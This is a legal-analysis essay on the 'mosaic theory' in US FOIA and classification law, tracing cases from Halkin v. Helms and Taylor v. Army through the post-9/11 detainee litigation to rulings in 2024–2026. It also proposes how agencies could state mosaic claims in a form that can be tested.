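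In *Halkin v. Helms* (D.C. Circuit, 1978), the plaintiffs argued that simply confirming or denying that the NSA had acquired their messages would not reveal which communication circuits it monitored. Judge Robb called this naive. He reasoned that if a foreign organisation had exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs and learned whose messages the NSA had and had not acquired, it could compare the circuits and work out which ones the agency was watching. Robb wrote that modern intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, because analysts can fit thousands of innocuous pieces into a clear picture. He quoted Haynsworth's 1972 passage in support.

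Robb also held that courts owe "utmost deference" to a claim of military or diplomatic secrecy, quoting the Supreme Court's 1974 decision on President Nixon's tapes. A court need only be satisfied that disclosure poses a reasonable danger. He noted that the corresponding phrase under FOIA was "substantial weight". On this basis the court upheld the privilege for everything, including Operation SHAMROCK, in which the NSA obtained copies of international telegrams. Congressional investigators had already published a great deal about SHAMROCK, and the trial judge had thought it too well known for a plain answer to do harm.

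When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Halkin* in January 1979, Judge Bazelon objected, joined by Chief Judge Wright. He had read the government's secret affidavits himself and thought the panel had taken them at face value. He also found it absurd that courts would scrutinize the government's claims more closely for a FOIA requester, who may have no particular need for a record, than for people suing over their constitutional rights. He predicted that plaintiffs would now file FOIA requests alongside their lawsuits to get the stricter review.

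The difference between the two standards soon narrowed, though not in the direction Bazelon wanted. In July 1980 Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, asked the Army for ratings of 168 battalions and separate commands, which together made up all its major combat units. Each unit had four ratings, for personnel, equipment on hand, equipment readiness and training, so his request covered up to 672 ratings. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's four ratings were unclassified, but its overall rating was at least Confidential. The Army argued that the regulation meant only the raw data behind the four ratings was unclassified, and that in any case all the ratings together were a classified compilation.

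General James Moore stated in one of the Army's affidavits that a unit's overall rating is typically the lowest of its four individual ratings. For example, a hypothetical battalion rated 1 (the best) for personnel, 1 for training, 2 for equipment on hand and 3 for equipment readiness would normally have an overall rating of 3. Someone with the four unclassified ratings could therefore usually work out the Confidential overall rating. The Army's regulation also contained a formula for combining the ratings of small units into ratings for brigades and divisions, so someone with all the numbers could calculate the readiness of the whole Army.

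This is the most convincing claim in the Exemption 1 cases because anyone can check each step from the items to the secret without trusting an official's guess about a foreign analyst. The same steps show that the Army made its mistake before the ratings were compiled. If four unclassified ratings reveal a Confidential one, the Army should have classified at least one of the four, as Quist's keystone principle requires. The Army went further. Its headquarters began to change the regulation within a week of hearing of Taylor's request, and in September 1980 it made every rating at least Confidential.

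The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could get around the compilation argument by requesting the ratings one unit at a time. In the D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), Senior Judge Cowen reversed the order and answered this point with an affidavit from General William Richardson. The general wrote that his office would have learned of any such attempt early, because whoever handled a request would have called the office and been told that the information could not be released. But an office that would refuse to release even one unit's ratings is already treating those ratings as secret. Richardson's answer supports the Army's claim that its regulation had been misread, but does little to support the claim that harmless numbers become harmful in bulk.

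Cowen still accepted the compilation claim. He relied on a 1979 Army regulation that allowed officials to classify a compilation if it provided an "added factor", so the phrase predates the Defense Department's rule of August 1982. He also cited the decision in Halperin's case against the NSC, which his own court had since affirmed without an opinion. Quist objected that the Army's combat potential was not an added factor, because a reader could deduce it from the individual ratings. The criticism is fair, since Cowen treated anything sensitive that a reader could work out from the collection as an added factor, which amounts to asking whether the collection is sensitive. Quist also suggested that the decision rested mostly on the Army's having always treated the ratings as classified. That is hard to reconcile with the opinion, in which Cowen expressly upheld the classification as a compilation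 and found it unnecessary to decide the rest.

Near the end of the opinion he wrote that the generals' affidavits deserved "the utmost deference", citing *Halkin*. *Halkin* was a state secrets case, in which Robb had given a different phrase for FOIA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), a newsletter for officials who handle requests, singled out the new phrase as significant. The same issue reported that a trial court had applied the mosaic approach to Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. The Navy had withheld figures for prescription drugs supplied to the office of Congress's physician. The records did not name the patients, but the judge reasoned that someone who already knew a little about a member's health might infer the rest from the drugs. The ruling was under appeal, so it is better evidence that the idea was spreading than that the law was settled.

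### What "utmost deference" means in practice

A FOIA judge who gives an agency's claims "substantial weight" or "utmost deference" must still decide the case afresh, but she asks only whether the agency's affidavit adequately explains how releasing a list could damage national security. Without that deference, she might ask whether the release would probably cause such damage.

A requester can use evidence to dispute an affidavit's factual statements about a record, such as how many pages it has or whether anyone has released it before. But courts defer to the agency's predictions, such as what a foreign analyst would infer from the record and how much that would matter, even when a highly qualified requester offers a competing prediction. Halperin had helped to create the system that the lists described, but the court did not treat his view that the lists would mislead an analyst as a factual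 dispute. A mosaic claim consists almost entirely of predictions, so deference helps the agency more in these cases than when it withholds the text of a war plan, for example.

Taylor's case shows that the standard can be met despite substantial contrary evidence. The trial judge had noted that at least 25 factors went into each rating, so the number alone revealed little. He had also noted that a former Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, had called the ratings "not exactly applicable in a wartime setting", and that for many years the regulations had described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. He thought the Army might have had political motives too. The D.C. Circuit found that none of this detracted from the generals' affidavits. The court also excused a possible breach of Army rules, which required a written explanation on any document classified as a compilation. There was no direct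 evidence that the two reports containing the ratings had one, but Cowen held that an omission would not have harmed Taylor because the Army had explained itself to him by letter.

The wording of the standard doesn't always predict how closely judges examine the evidence. In *Halkin*, the standard was "utmost deference", but the appeals judges read the secret affidavits and testimony themselves because the plaintiffs could not continue their lawsuit without the information. Oberdorfer applied the supposedly stricter "substantial weight" standard but never looked at the lists he let the NSC withhold. Bazelon predicted that plaintiffs would gain from FOIA's closer review, but he assumed that judges would use their power to check. In mosaic cases they were reluctant to do so, and courts continued to defer after the attacks of September 2001.

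### Universities as clues

The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA funded MKULTRA, a research programme meant to counter Soviet and Chinese advances in brainwashing and interrogation, and contracted parts of the work to universities, research foundations and similar bodies. In 1977 the plaintiffs asked for the names of the institutions and people who had done the work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the CIA had declassified the disputed information years earlier, so the case did not depend on Exemption 1. The agency relied on Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. In this case, the other statute made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods.

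According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, the appeals court would protect a researcher as an intelligence source only if the CIA could show that it needed to offer confidentiality to get that kind of information. Chief Justice Burger dropped that condition. He counted anyone who supplied information related to the agency's intelligence function as a source, and the researchers had done so. Justices Marshall and Brennan agreed that the appeals court's test was too narrow, but the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Give CIA Sweeping Secrecy Powers* reported that they thought the majority had gone too far.

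The Court also let the Director withhold the names of the institutions, although an institution was not itself the source he was protecting. According to the Court's official summary, an observer who knew about the programme and learned where the research took place could "deduce the identities of the protected individual researchers". This would be easier at a small foundation with one psychiatrist than at a large university, which might have had dozens of plausible candidates. The Court found the Director's conclusion reasonable.

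This is a mosaic argument in substance, and it has an advantage over the claims about lists because the Court knew that the CIA was protecting particular names and could see how a university's name might lead to a researcher's. But the decision rests on a statute about intelligence sources, which an official can't rely on to classify a compilation under the executive order.

### The research bibliographies

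The case closest to a dispute over a modern research database was brought by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation. It asked the Defense Department for the same bulletins that Florence had sued over, including every issue from 1983. The decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) is the fullest judicial discussion of how a list can reveal more than its individual entries, although some of the judges' reasoning was exploratory.

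The Department issued a bulletin every two weeks. By its own description, each one cited every technical report that was classified or of limited distribution, with its author, date, sponsor, subject, contract number, classification and a summary of its contents, followed by eight indexes. The bulletins left out Top Secret reports and any entry that itself contained classified information, so the Department was withholding a collection of unclassified entries. It argued that a person who read them all could infer the direction of American research into weapons and defences. A district court ruled for the Department without a trial, relying on three government affidavits over one from the AFSC's expert, David Johnson of the Center for Defense Information.

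The AFSC did not contest the compilation theory, only its application to the bulletins. Judge Becker, writing for himself and Judge Sloviter, endorsed the theory and cited Halperin's case against the NSC in a note. Because nobody had argued against the theory, the decision supports it less strongly than the confident wording suggests. It is more useful as guidance on how to apply the theory.

#### Projects that disappear

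Much of the argument was about research that dropped out of the bulletins. The AFSC pointed out that a project would stop appearing either when it neared success, because the later reports would be Top Secret, or when the Department gave up on it, so a foreign reader could not tell which had happened. Becker answered that the reader would still know it was one or the other, and could concentrate his spies on a shorter list of subjects.

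He was right in principle, but the value of the clue depends on how many subjects disappear from the bulletins each year, and the opinion does not give that number. If the bulletins cover 1,000 subjects and ten are about to become Top Secret, a spy who picks a subject at random has a 1% chance of finding one of the ten. If 100 subjects disappear in a year, including those ten, a spy who picks among the missing subjects has a 10% chance. If 500 disappear, because researchers constantly drop one line of work for another, his chance is only 2%. The AFSC's objection is therefore weak if the Department's research programme was stable and strong if it changed quickly, but the judges did not ask which was the case.

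#### Three ways a list can reveal more than its entries

The AFSC also argued that FOIA's duty to release harmless parts required the Department to release every entry that was not itself classified. Green had held this about the same bulletins eleven years earlier, but Becker rejected the argument without discussing her decision. He reasoned that an agency needs the compilation theory only when the individual items are unclassified, since it can withhold classified items without it. If the agency then had to release every unclassified item, the theory would never protect anything.

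He did not reject the duty entirely. Because neither side had examined how a compilation might cause harm, he listed the ways the judges could think of and considered what an agency could remove in each case.

The order in which officials produced documents may reveal something that no single document does, as in the NSC's lists. If that worried the Department, it could delete the dates or otherwise hide the order, and release the rest.

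Releasing one, two or three entries does no significant damage, but at some point a reader has enough of them to guess the overall picture. The duty to release harmless parts would suggest releasing as many entries as possible short of that point. Becker was "most reluctant" to say where the point lay and deferred to the Department's expertise.

A knowledgeable reader might draw conclusions from seeing several reports on connected subjects. How much he could learn would depend on how much each entry contained. If the damaging details were in the abstracts, the Department might be able to delete those and release the titles. But the titles alone might do harm.

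The court had no clear way to say how many entries could safely be released, the same difficulty as in the guide that left one missile silo's location unclassified but classified all 500 together. It left that decision to the Department, which could withhold the whole collection without naming a safe number of entries, even though its own theory implied that there was one. An agency has some reason to refuse even a small batch, since other people could ask for other batches, but that argument would also justify refusing a single entry, which everyone agreed was harmless.

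#### Counting the abstracts

Whether the bulletins contained many abstracts now mattered a great deal, and the two sides' experts disagreed. Johnson had looked at four of the 26 issues from 1983 and swore that "very few" of the reports had summaries. Paul Robey, deputy administrator of the Defense Technical Information Center, which held the Department's files on the reports, said a computer search had found 12,334 entries for 1983, of which 9,083, or about 74%, had an abstract.

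In a note, the judges mistakenly estimated that Johnson had reviewed about 475 entries. The year's 12,334 entries were spread over 26 issues, or about 474 per issue, so four issues would hold about 1,900 entries, roughly 15% of the total. The judges seem to have divided by 26 and forgotten to multiply by four.

The correction gives Johnson's evidence more weight. If 74% of entries had abstracts, his four issues should have contained about 1,400, which he could hardly have called very few. Even in a single issue he should have seen about 350. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with either sample size, so the two men were probably counting different things. Robey had searched a computer file, because his agency kept no archive of the printed bulletins, and he warned that the file changed from time to time. He never said that the abstracts in the file also appeared in print. Johnson also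 swore that most entries lacked "a full abstract", a weaker statement that would fit a bulletin full of short or partial summaries.

#### Entries that were already public

Johnson also swore that a significant number of the entries appeared in substantially the same form in the catalogue of the National Technical Information Service, a government distributor of technical reports, and that public libraries across the country held this catalogue. Becker thought this raised a factual question that the lower court should not have decided without a trial, because it was unclear how many entries overlapped and what the catalogue's versions looked like.

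He suggested that identical entries in an identical arrangement might pose no problem. If the arrangement differed, though, a reader might still learn something from the bulletins that he couldn't learn from the catalogue. The Department's description offers a plausible example. A bulletin entry told the reader the report's classification and who could receive it, and its presence there showed that the report was restricted, while a catalogue entry with the same title might reveal none of this. Publishing the pieces therefore does not automatically make the collection harmless, at least when the government compiled it and its selection reflects inside knowledge, but it does shift attention to what the government's arrangement adds.

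#### The remand and what followed

The court sent the case back to the district court to determine how many entries had abstracts, and what danger there would be if few did. It suggested that the lower court also look into the public catalogue. Becker wrote that if a significant percentage had abstracts, the judges would "doubtless be obliged to affirm". If few did, they might still have to defer to the Department, but they preferred not to decide that yet. The Department could also file better affidavits and ask again for judgment without a trial. The court left open the Department's other ground, a statute on military technical data that cannot be exported without a licence, because that too depended on how much the entries disclosed.

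Judge Garth dissented because he thought the remand was unnecessary. The majority had accepted that the titles alone could reveal sensitive information when compiled, and had found the Department's judgment reasonable, so he argued that it made no difference whether abstracts accompanied the titles. His argument works if the Department's claim was about the number of entries, a question the majority had left to the Department's expertise. The remand makes sense only if the claim was about inferences from related topics, where the length of each entry matters. The Department had never had to choose between these claims, and its affidavits could support either.

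The AFSC gained little when the case came up again in the district court. According to *Classification of Compilations of Information*, the Department had by then stopped publishing the bulletins and replaced them with a document that omitted some of the information, so the AFSC could get that sort of material in future. The AFSC argued that the replacement proved the Department could separate the harmless parts of the old bulletins too, but the court still refused to order their release. The court filed no written opinion, so Quist learned the outcome from Julie Shapiro, the AFSC's lawyer. She represented the losing side, but she had no obvious reason to misreport her own defeat.

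A committee report from DTIC, Robey's agency, suggests a more ordinary reason for the change. It recommended ending the bulletin because subscriptions were falling and many of the agency's users could not get it, and proposed replacing it with an unclassified monthly list with indexes, for limited distribution. The old issues stayed secret, but if this list was the replacement Quist described, the agency had concluded that it could publish a comprehensive list of its new reports without classifying it.

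## Whether a mosaic claim can be tested

One way to test a claim that a list reveals a secret is to give the list to a knowledgeable reader and see what they work out. American courts have rarely asked for such evidence. By 1987 they were relying instead on officials' sworn predictions of what a foreign analyst would infer, and after the September 2001 attacks they accepted such predictions about unclassified records too.

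### Claims that nothing could disprove

David Pozen set out the problem in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* note on the mosaic theory and FOIA. He accepted the theory as a description of intelligence work. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes him as saying that separate items of little use to their holder "can take on added significance" in combination with others. But he criticized the government for applying the theory in ways that made its claims impossible to disprove.

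Jaffer distinguishes between mosaic theory as a description and as an argument. The description is that separate facts can reveal a secret when combined. An agency that withholds a record is making a more specific claim, that this particular record would combine with certain other facts to reveal a certain secret. The description is true even if that claim is false, so an official who supports the claim by repeating the description has offered no evidence for it.

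The 1980 ruling in *Halperin v. CIA* is a clear example. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* dates the spread of such arguments from it. The CIA had refused to release how much it paid in legal fees. The D.C. Circuit saw no apparent way the figures could endanger national security, but it upheld the refusal because they might combine with "other small leads" to identify a covert transaction. Even if a requester showed that the figures matched nothing in the public record, the agency could still answer that a foreign service might hold a private lead.

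In 2004 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states, went further in *Bassiouni v. CIA*. The court let the CIA withhold all the information the agency had taken from public sources, because an employee who sorted the harmless items from the rest might miss a clue that a foreign service would catch. On this reasoning, the agency may not have noticed the danger, so no official could describe it. Schulhofer concluded that mosaic arguments "in effect force courts to abdicate their reviewing function altogether".

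Christina Wells, a law professor, has criticised the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *CIA v. Sims* for the deference it encouraged. The Court had reasoned that the Director of Central Intelligence, unlike judges, must be familiar with "the whole picture". Schulhofer, who cites Wells's work, also finds that deference became especially dominant after *Sims*. The criticism is most convincing where later judges used the Court's language in cases without similar facts. In *Sims*, the CIA was protecting the names of particular researchers. A court that quotes the decision to support an unspecified inference about an unspecified secret is relying on much weaker evidence.

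### The names of the September 11 detainees

The Justice Department and other agencies questioned more than a thousand people after the September 11 attacks. The government detained over 700 people on immigration charges and 134 on federal criminal charges, and held an undisclosed number as witnesses for grand juries. In October 2001 the Center for National Security Studies and other groups asked for the detainees' names and lawyers, the dates and places of their arrest and release, and the reasons for holding them. The groups cited press reports of mistreatment.

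The government did not claim that this information was classified. It relied mainly on Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". Its evidence was sworn statements by senior officials James Reynolds of the Justice Department and Dale Watson of the FBI. A district judge ordered the Department to release the names, partly because she thought an agency could make a mosaic claim only under Exemption 1. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order by two votes to one in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). Judge Sentelle wrote for the majority that deference depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption the agency invokes.

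Sentelle reasoned that each name might be trivial, but a complete list would give terrorist groups a "composite picture" of the investigation. A group knows roughly where its own members were in September 2001, so it could see from the list which places investigators had concentrated on and which members they had missed. The dates and places of arrest would also show the order in which the investigation had moved. He let the Department withhold the names of the detainees' lawyers too, because reporters could contact the lawyers and rebuild the list.

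The groups replied that terrorists probably already knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle wrote that the judges had "no way of assessing that likelihood". FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency, so an unresolved doubt should normally count against secrecy. His better answers were that an official list would confirm what a group only suspected, and that it would name people outside the group whom investigators had held as acquaintances or possible witnesses. Reynolds had also sworn that a group might not know about a member whom the government had detained briefly, released and kept under surveillance.

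Judge Tatel, dissenting, agreed that the government could probably withhold some of the information, but objected that the majority had filled gaps in the evidence with its own guesses. Watson had written his statement for cases about closing deportation hearings, where the concern was evidence about particular people. The groups had not asked for such evidence. Reynolds had conceded that some detainees had turned out to have no link to terrorism and no useful information. When the groups sued, prosecutors had charged only one detainee over the September 11 attacks and 108 with any federal crime.

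The government had also announced several names itself, including José Padilla's, whose arrest the Attorney General described at a press conference. Its lawyers explained in a brief that it might make such disclosures for strategic reasons. Tatel replied that judges owe deference to an agency's expertise, not to its lawyers, and that an official should have given the explanation under oath, as the CIA's Director had in *Sims*. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Tatel wrote that the majority's approach "drastically diminishes, if not eliminates" the courts' role in such cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2004.

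### One FBI statement before two courts

Two federal appeals courts had already considered Watson's statement in 2002 and reached opposite results. The government had closed the deportation hearings of immigration detainees it considered to be of "special interest", and newspapers sued for access under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit allowed the closures in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, but the Sixth Circuit held in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* that the Constitution forbade a blanket closure.

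The Third Circuit judges admitted that Watson's claims were "to some degree speculative", but they were reluctant to examine how credible his concerns were. The Sixth Circuit judges also accepted that courts must defer to the executive on terrorism, but they distinguished information about an investigation from access to the proceeding in which the government decides whether to deport someone. The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about how much the government must show before it closes every hearing of a certain kind, and only the judges who required little found the mosaic argument persuasive.

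According to Just Security, the Third Circuit reasoned that evidence presented at a hearing could help terrorists change their behaviour and evade detection, and that the absence of evidence could also help them by showing what investigators had not yet discovered. Either effect is possible, but together the two arguments apply to every hearing, whatever is said in it, so no fact about a particular detainee could count against closing that person's hearing. A judge could avoid this by asking how much a given hearing would reveal and to whom, and by closing only the hearings, or parts of hearings, that would reveal a great deal.

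### How often weak explanations succeed

Perlin's *Defense and Deference* (2020) measured how carefully courts examine Exemption 1 claims in general. Perlin assessed the quality of agencies' sworn declarations and indexes of withheld records, then modelled whether it affected the result. Earlier researchers had looked for factors that predict who wins, such as whether a judge reads the records in private. The courts in Perlin's study upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time when the submissions were substandard, and the quality of the declaration had no statistically significant effect on who won.

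An official can write a bad description of a real secret, so these results don't show that three-quarters of the poorly defended records were harmless. The lack of a significant effect is weaker evidence than the 76.2%, since a study can miss a modest effect if it includes few cases or few good submissions. But the 76.2% is hard to reconcile with judges holding agencies to the burden of proof, because a substandard submission should then usually lose, or at least lead the judge to demand a better one.

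Perlin also described a case in which someone did check the withheld documents. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents totaling 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed special master read a representative sample. The Department then reconsidered some of its decisions and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The Department had not indicated in its submissions that it was withholding a published news story.

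She proposed that officials should have to state the probability that disclosure would damage national security. This would be especially useful for mosaic claims, which usually depend on several events in a row. A foreign service must obtain the released item, hold the other pieces, combine them correctly and then do something harmful with the result. Suppose that each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. An official could truthfully say of every step that it might well occur, but the chance of the whole sequence would be

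0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. Whether 6% is enough for an official to "reasonably" expect damage is a legal question that the executive order leaves open, but at least a judge would know what she was deciding. An official could of course invent a high number. If he gave numbers in many cases, outsiders might eventually compare them with what happened after courts ordered releases or after leaks, but most withheld records would never provide a check.

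### The government's replies

Officials have a good reason for keeping their explanations vague. If the CIA explained that disclosing a legal fee would expose a covert transaction because a foreign bank has a record of a payment of the same size, the explanation would itself expose the transaction. Releasing nine records and withholding a tenth can also show readers where to look. An agency that must prove each inference in open court may have to choose between losing the case and revealing the secret.

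Judges also know less than officials do about what information an adversary already has, which often determines whether an item is dangerous. Sentelle thought that judges were in "an extremely poor position to second-guess" counterterrorism officials. Courts also cannot undo a mistaken disclosure, but a record they wrongly keep secret may still be released later.

Schulhofer answered that judges tend to treat wrongful secrecy as harmless. It can do harm, as in the detention case, where the groups wanted to know whether the government was abusing people in custody and an answer twenty years later would have been of little use to them. He also noted that FOIA releases have caused no known damage to national security, and that there is no recorded mishap in criminal trials where judges handle large amounts of classified material. But he conceded that judges have used their FOIA powers with restraint,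 so we can't tell from this record what would happen if they ordered releases more freely.

The government's remaining reply is that a judge can review the evidence privately. This works well for an ordinary secret, since a judge who reads a war plan can recognize it as one. It works badly for a mosaic claim if she reads only the withheld record. A legal fee that looks harmless on its own will look harmless to her too, unless the agency explains the other pieces of information it could be combined with. Tatel proposed that officials give this explanation, in a secret affidavit where necessary, and said it would probably deserve deference.

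A secret affidavit removes most of the worry about spelling out the inference, because the adversary doesn't see it. But the requester can't see it either, and so can't point out that the inference fails or that the supposed secret is in a library. A judge could reduce this problem by appointing someone with a security clearance to argue the other side, much as the court in the *Washington Post* case used a special master. None of these measures helps to test the *Bassiouni* argument, that a clue may exist which the agency has missed, because the agency has nothing to put in the affidavit. That argument would equally justify withholding any record, so a court that takes the burden of proof seriously has to reject it.

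### What a testable claim would state

An agency can make a mosaic claim specific enough to test if it states four things, some of them in private if necessary:

1. The items: which entries or records it wants to withhold, and which other facts they would combine with.
2. The inference: what conclusion someone would draw from the combination, and by what steps.
3. The reader: who could not already draw that conclusion from what they have.
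4. The harm: what that reader would do with the conclusion, and how this would damage national security.

The inference and the reader can be written as a comparison. If *s* is the secret, K is what the reader already knows and M is the withheld material, the claim is that

P(*s* | K and M) is substantially greater than P(*s* | K).

An agency could estimate by experiment how much the withheld items would help an adversary. It might give ten analysts the public sources and whatever it believes the adversary holds, and give ten others the same material plus the withheld items. If two analysts in the first group and eight in the second identify the secret, the items matter. If eight in each group do, the secret can be worked out without the items, and withholding them protects little. The experiment would not measure the harm from disclosure, which remains a prediction, and it would depend on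 a good guess about the adversary's private knowledge. Even with these limits, it could show that a mosaic claim is wrong.

In the early 1980s, FBI director William Webster wrote about a Bureau test called Operation Mosaic, which looked at whether people could combine innocuous records released under FOIA to expose the Bureau's sources and investigations. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, later requested the records of the test. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (December 2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the Bureau had not adequately explained why certain files were irrelevant or how it knew that others no longer existed. According to a request published by MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, the FBI had never made the details or results public. Webster's account is some evidence that such inferences happen, but nobody outside the Bureau can tell how often the testers succeeded or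 how much they already knew.

The detention case shows what the four requirements would change. The groups asked for several kinds of information, and the government's evidence was much better for some than for others:

| Information | Inference | Reader who lacked it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of terrorist group members | Which members investigators had found | The group, at least for members held briefly | Intimidation of witnesses, changed plans |
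| Names of people with no link to terrorism | Reynolds did not explain one | Not stated | Not shown |
| Dates and places of arrest | Where investigators looked, and in what order | Groups without full knowledge of the arrests | Evasion of the investigation |
| Dates of release | None given, according to Tatel | Not stated | Not shown |
| Lawyers' names | The detainees' names | Anyone without the list | The same as for the names |

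The government's argument about completeness is sound for members of a terrorist group. Suppose a group has lost contact with one of its members and thinks there is an 80% chance that the government is holding him. If the government has published half of the detainees' names, chosen at random, and his is missing, the chance falls only to about 67%, since he may be in the unpublished half. If the government publishes every name and his is missing, the chance falls to zero. So Sentelle was right that the earlier announcements did not make the rest of the names harmless.

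The same reasoning gives much less support for withholding the names of detainees whom no terrorist had heard of. Sentelle suggested that they might have attended the same mosques as the hijackers or known them socially, but Reynolds had not sworn to this. A list of detainees might also mislead a reader about where the investigation was focused. In Tatel's example, investigators detain two people in Detroit while questioning a thousand in Chicago.

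A serious argument against releasing only the names of the people the government had cleared is that anyone who knew a man had been in custody, and did not find him on the list, would learn that investigators were still interested in him. If this was the danger, an official could have said so in a secret affidavit, and a judge could have weighed it. The dates of release needed their own explanation, because someone might use them with the dates of arrest to calculate how long the government had held people without charge. On the evidence before the court, the four requirements would have supported withholding the members' names and probably the details of arrest, but the Department would have had to go back and justify withholding the rest.

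### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

Courts have rejected some mosaic claims, including in a 2005 California decision that Schulhofer cites. He wrote about a decade ago that judicial oversight was becoming "increasingly vigorous". Some judges have accepted mosaic claims only after looking at the details. According to Lawfare, Judge Randolph Moss ruled in 2017 that the FBI could withhold internal notes on how it had processed earlier requests, but only case by case, where a knowledgeable requester could use them to build a mosaic. In 2020 another judge accepted that the FBI had checked records for a mosaic effect, and the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020) notes that the Bureau had described the investigations at risk.

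The clearest recent rejection of a mosaic claim came in *Tobias v. NIH*, a case about records of COVID-19 research held by the National Institutes of Health. According to FOIA Advisor (2026), the judge upheld some redactions but rejected others because the agency had not adequately supported its mosaic theory. The case concerned personal privacy under Exemption 6, where courts have no tradition of deferring to military or intelligence expertise, so it is limited evidence of how they would treat a national security claim.

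Agencies can also lose Exemption 1 cases when they explain too little. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, finding that it had used "identical boilerplate language" for every Exemption 1 withholding without addressing the particular harm, according to the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). But two months earlier the D.C. Circuit had ruled for the government in another suit by the same organisation, in which the agencies had refused to confirm or deny that they held the requested surveillance records. The judges accepted the agencies' affidavits on the harm to national security, according to the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. DOJ* (2025).

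Private review has been just as uneven. In *Hettena v. CIA*, both the district judge and the D.C. Circuit judges read the full disputed report by the CIA's inspector general.

According to the Department of Justice's *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025), Judge Nichols relied partly on a classified declaration in August 2025 to uphold the CIA's redactions to an assessment of Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses among American officials abroad. But in a 2026 case about a woman's service at the CIA, the judge declined to read the records, two of which were more than fifty years old, because the agency had given a plausible and sufficiently detailed explanation (Mulvey, *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*, 2026).

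Courts have not clearly become stricter in reviewing mosaic claims. A handful of reported decisions can't show how often requesters win, and requesters have mostly won because the agency hadn't explained its claim, a failure courts were already criticising in the 1970s. Perlin's figures also give reason to doubt that the more vigorous oversight Schulhofer described had become the norm by 2020. A requester who wins because of a missing explanation may still not get the records. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for Shapiro in 2019, it told the district court to let the FBI submit further evidence and ask for judgment again. An agency in that position can win with a more detailed affidavit, even if nobody has checked whether a reader could draw the inference the affidavit describes.

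## What the government can do about private authors and public sources

Someone who writes a review from published papers has usually promised the government nothing, and the government doesn't hold her draft. Marchetti, by contrast, had signed a secrecy agreement with the CIA, and the FOIA plaintiffs wanted records that an agency already held. An official would have to satisfy the government control requirement before classifying the review. Even then the marking would not bind her, so the government would need a contract, a statute or a court order to stop her from publishing.

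### What counts as government information

Obama's order twice limits classification to information that the US government owns, produced, had produced or controls. This limit is one of the four conditions for classifying anything, and it is also part of the definition of "information" in section 6.1. The order therefore does not cover a paper that a private institute wrote with its own money, however dangerous its contents.

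The order does not define "control", but its implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) define it as "the authority of the agency that originates information", or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. The CIA's own rules, also in the Code, describe control as ownership of records or authority under a federal statute or privilege to regulate access to them. Both definitions concern a legal power. An agency that downloads a private paper can restrict access to its own copy, but it has no power over the author's copy. The online Code, with amendments up to July 2026, still bases the classification rules on Obama's order.

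A harder case arises when an author works out something that the government already keeps secret, for example by finding a laboratory's classified location from planning notices and job advertisements. An official could argue that the government controls the location everywhere because it is the same knowledge whoever has it, but that reading would give the government control over any correct guess about a secret. It also fits badly with a definition that depends on an agency's authority over access. In addition, section 5.5 of the order lets agencies punish only government officers and employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees for revealing classified information, and the author is none of these.

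Obama's order defines a compilation as "an aggregation of preexisting unclassified items of information". If "information" has its defined meaning there, each item must already be government information, and even an agency's own collection of fifty private papers would fall outside section 1.7(e). An official could answer that the agency's copies qualify because the agency controls them. The dispute would rarely matter, because an analyst who studies the papers at work produces conclusions for the government, and an original classifier can classify those under the ordinary conditions without relying on section 1.7(e).

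### Money, contracts and clearances

An author's connection with the government can affect whether it may classify her work. Information "produced by or for" the government includes a report that an agency commissions from a consultancy, even if every source in it is a newspaper. Research done under a grant is less clear. The researcher usually picks the question, keeps the copyright and publishes the results, while the government gets a licence to use them, so it would be a stretch to say that she produced the paper for the government. But Obama listed grantees among the people who may originate information that needs classification, and his definition of agency records includes a grantee's files if the terms of the grant put them under the agency's control. An agency has something close to the power to regulate access if the grant lets it refuse publication, but not if the grant only entitles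 it to a copy of the final paper.

Some contracts restrict unclassified work too. The 2016 version of a standard Defense Department clause requires a contractor to get written approval before releasing unclassified information connected with the contract, unless the information is already public or comes from a project that the contracting officer has declared to be fundamental research. A literature review written under such a contract would need the approval or the declaration before release, because its conclusions are not yet public even though the papers it covers are.

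A security clearance comes with a non-disclosure agreement, though it does not turn everything its holder writes into government information. Intelligence agencies also require staff to submit manuscripts on related subjects for review, even after they leave. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book because he had broken his agreement.

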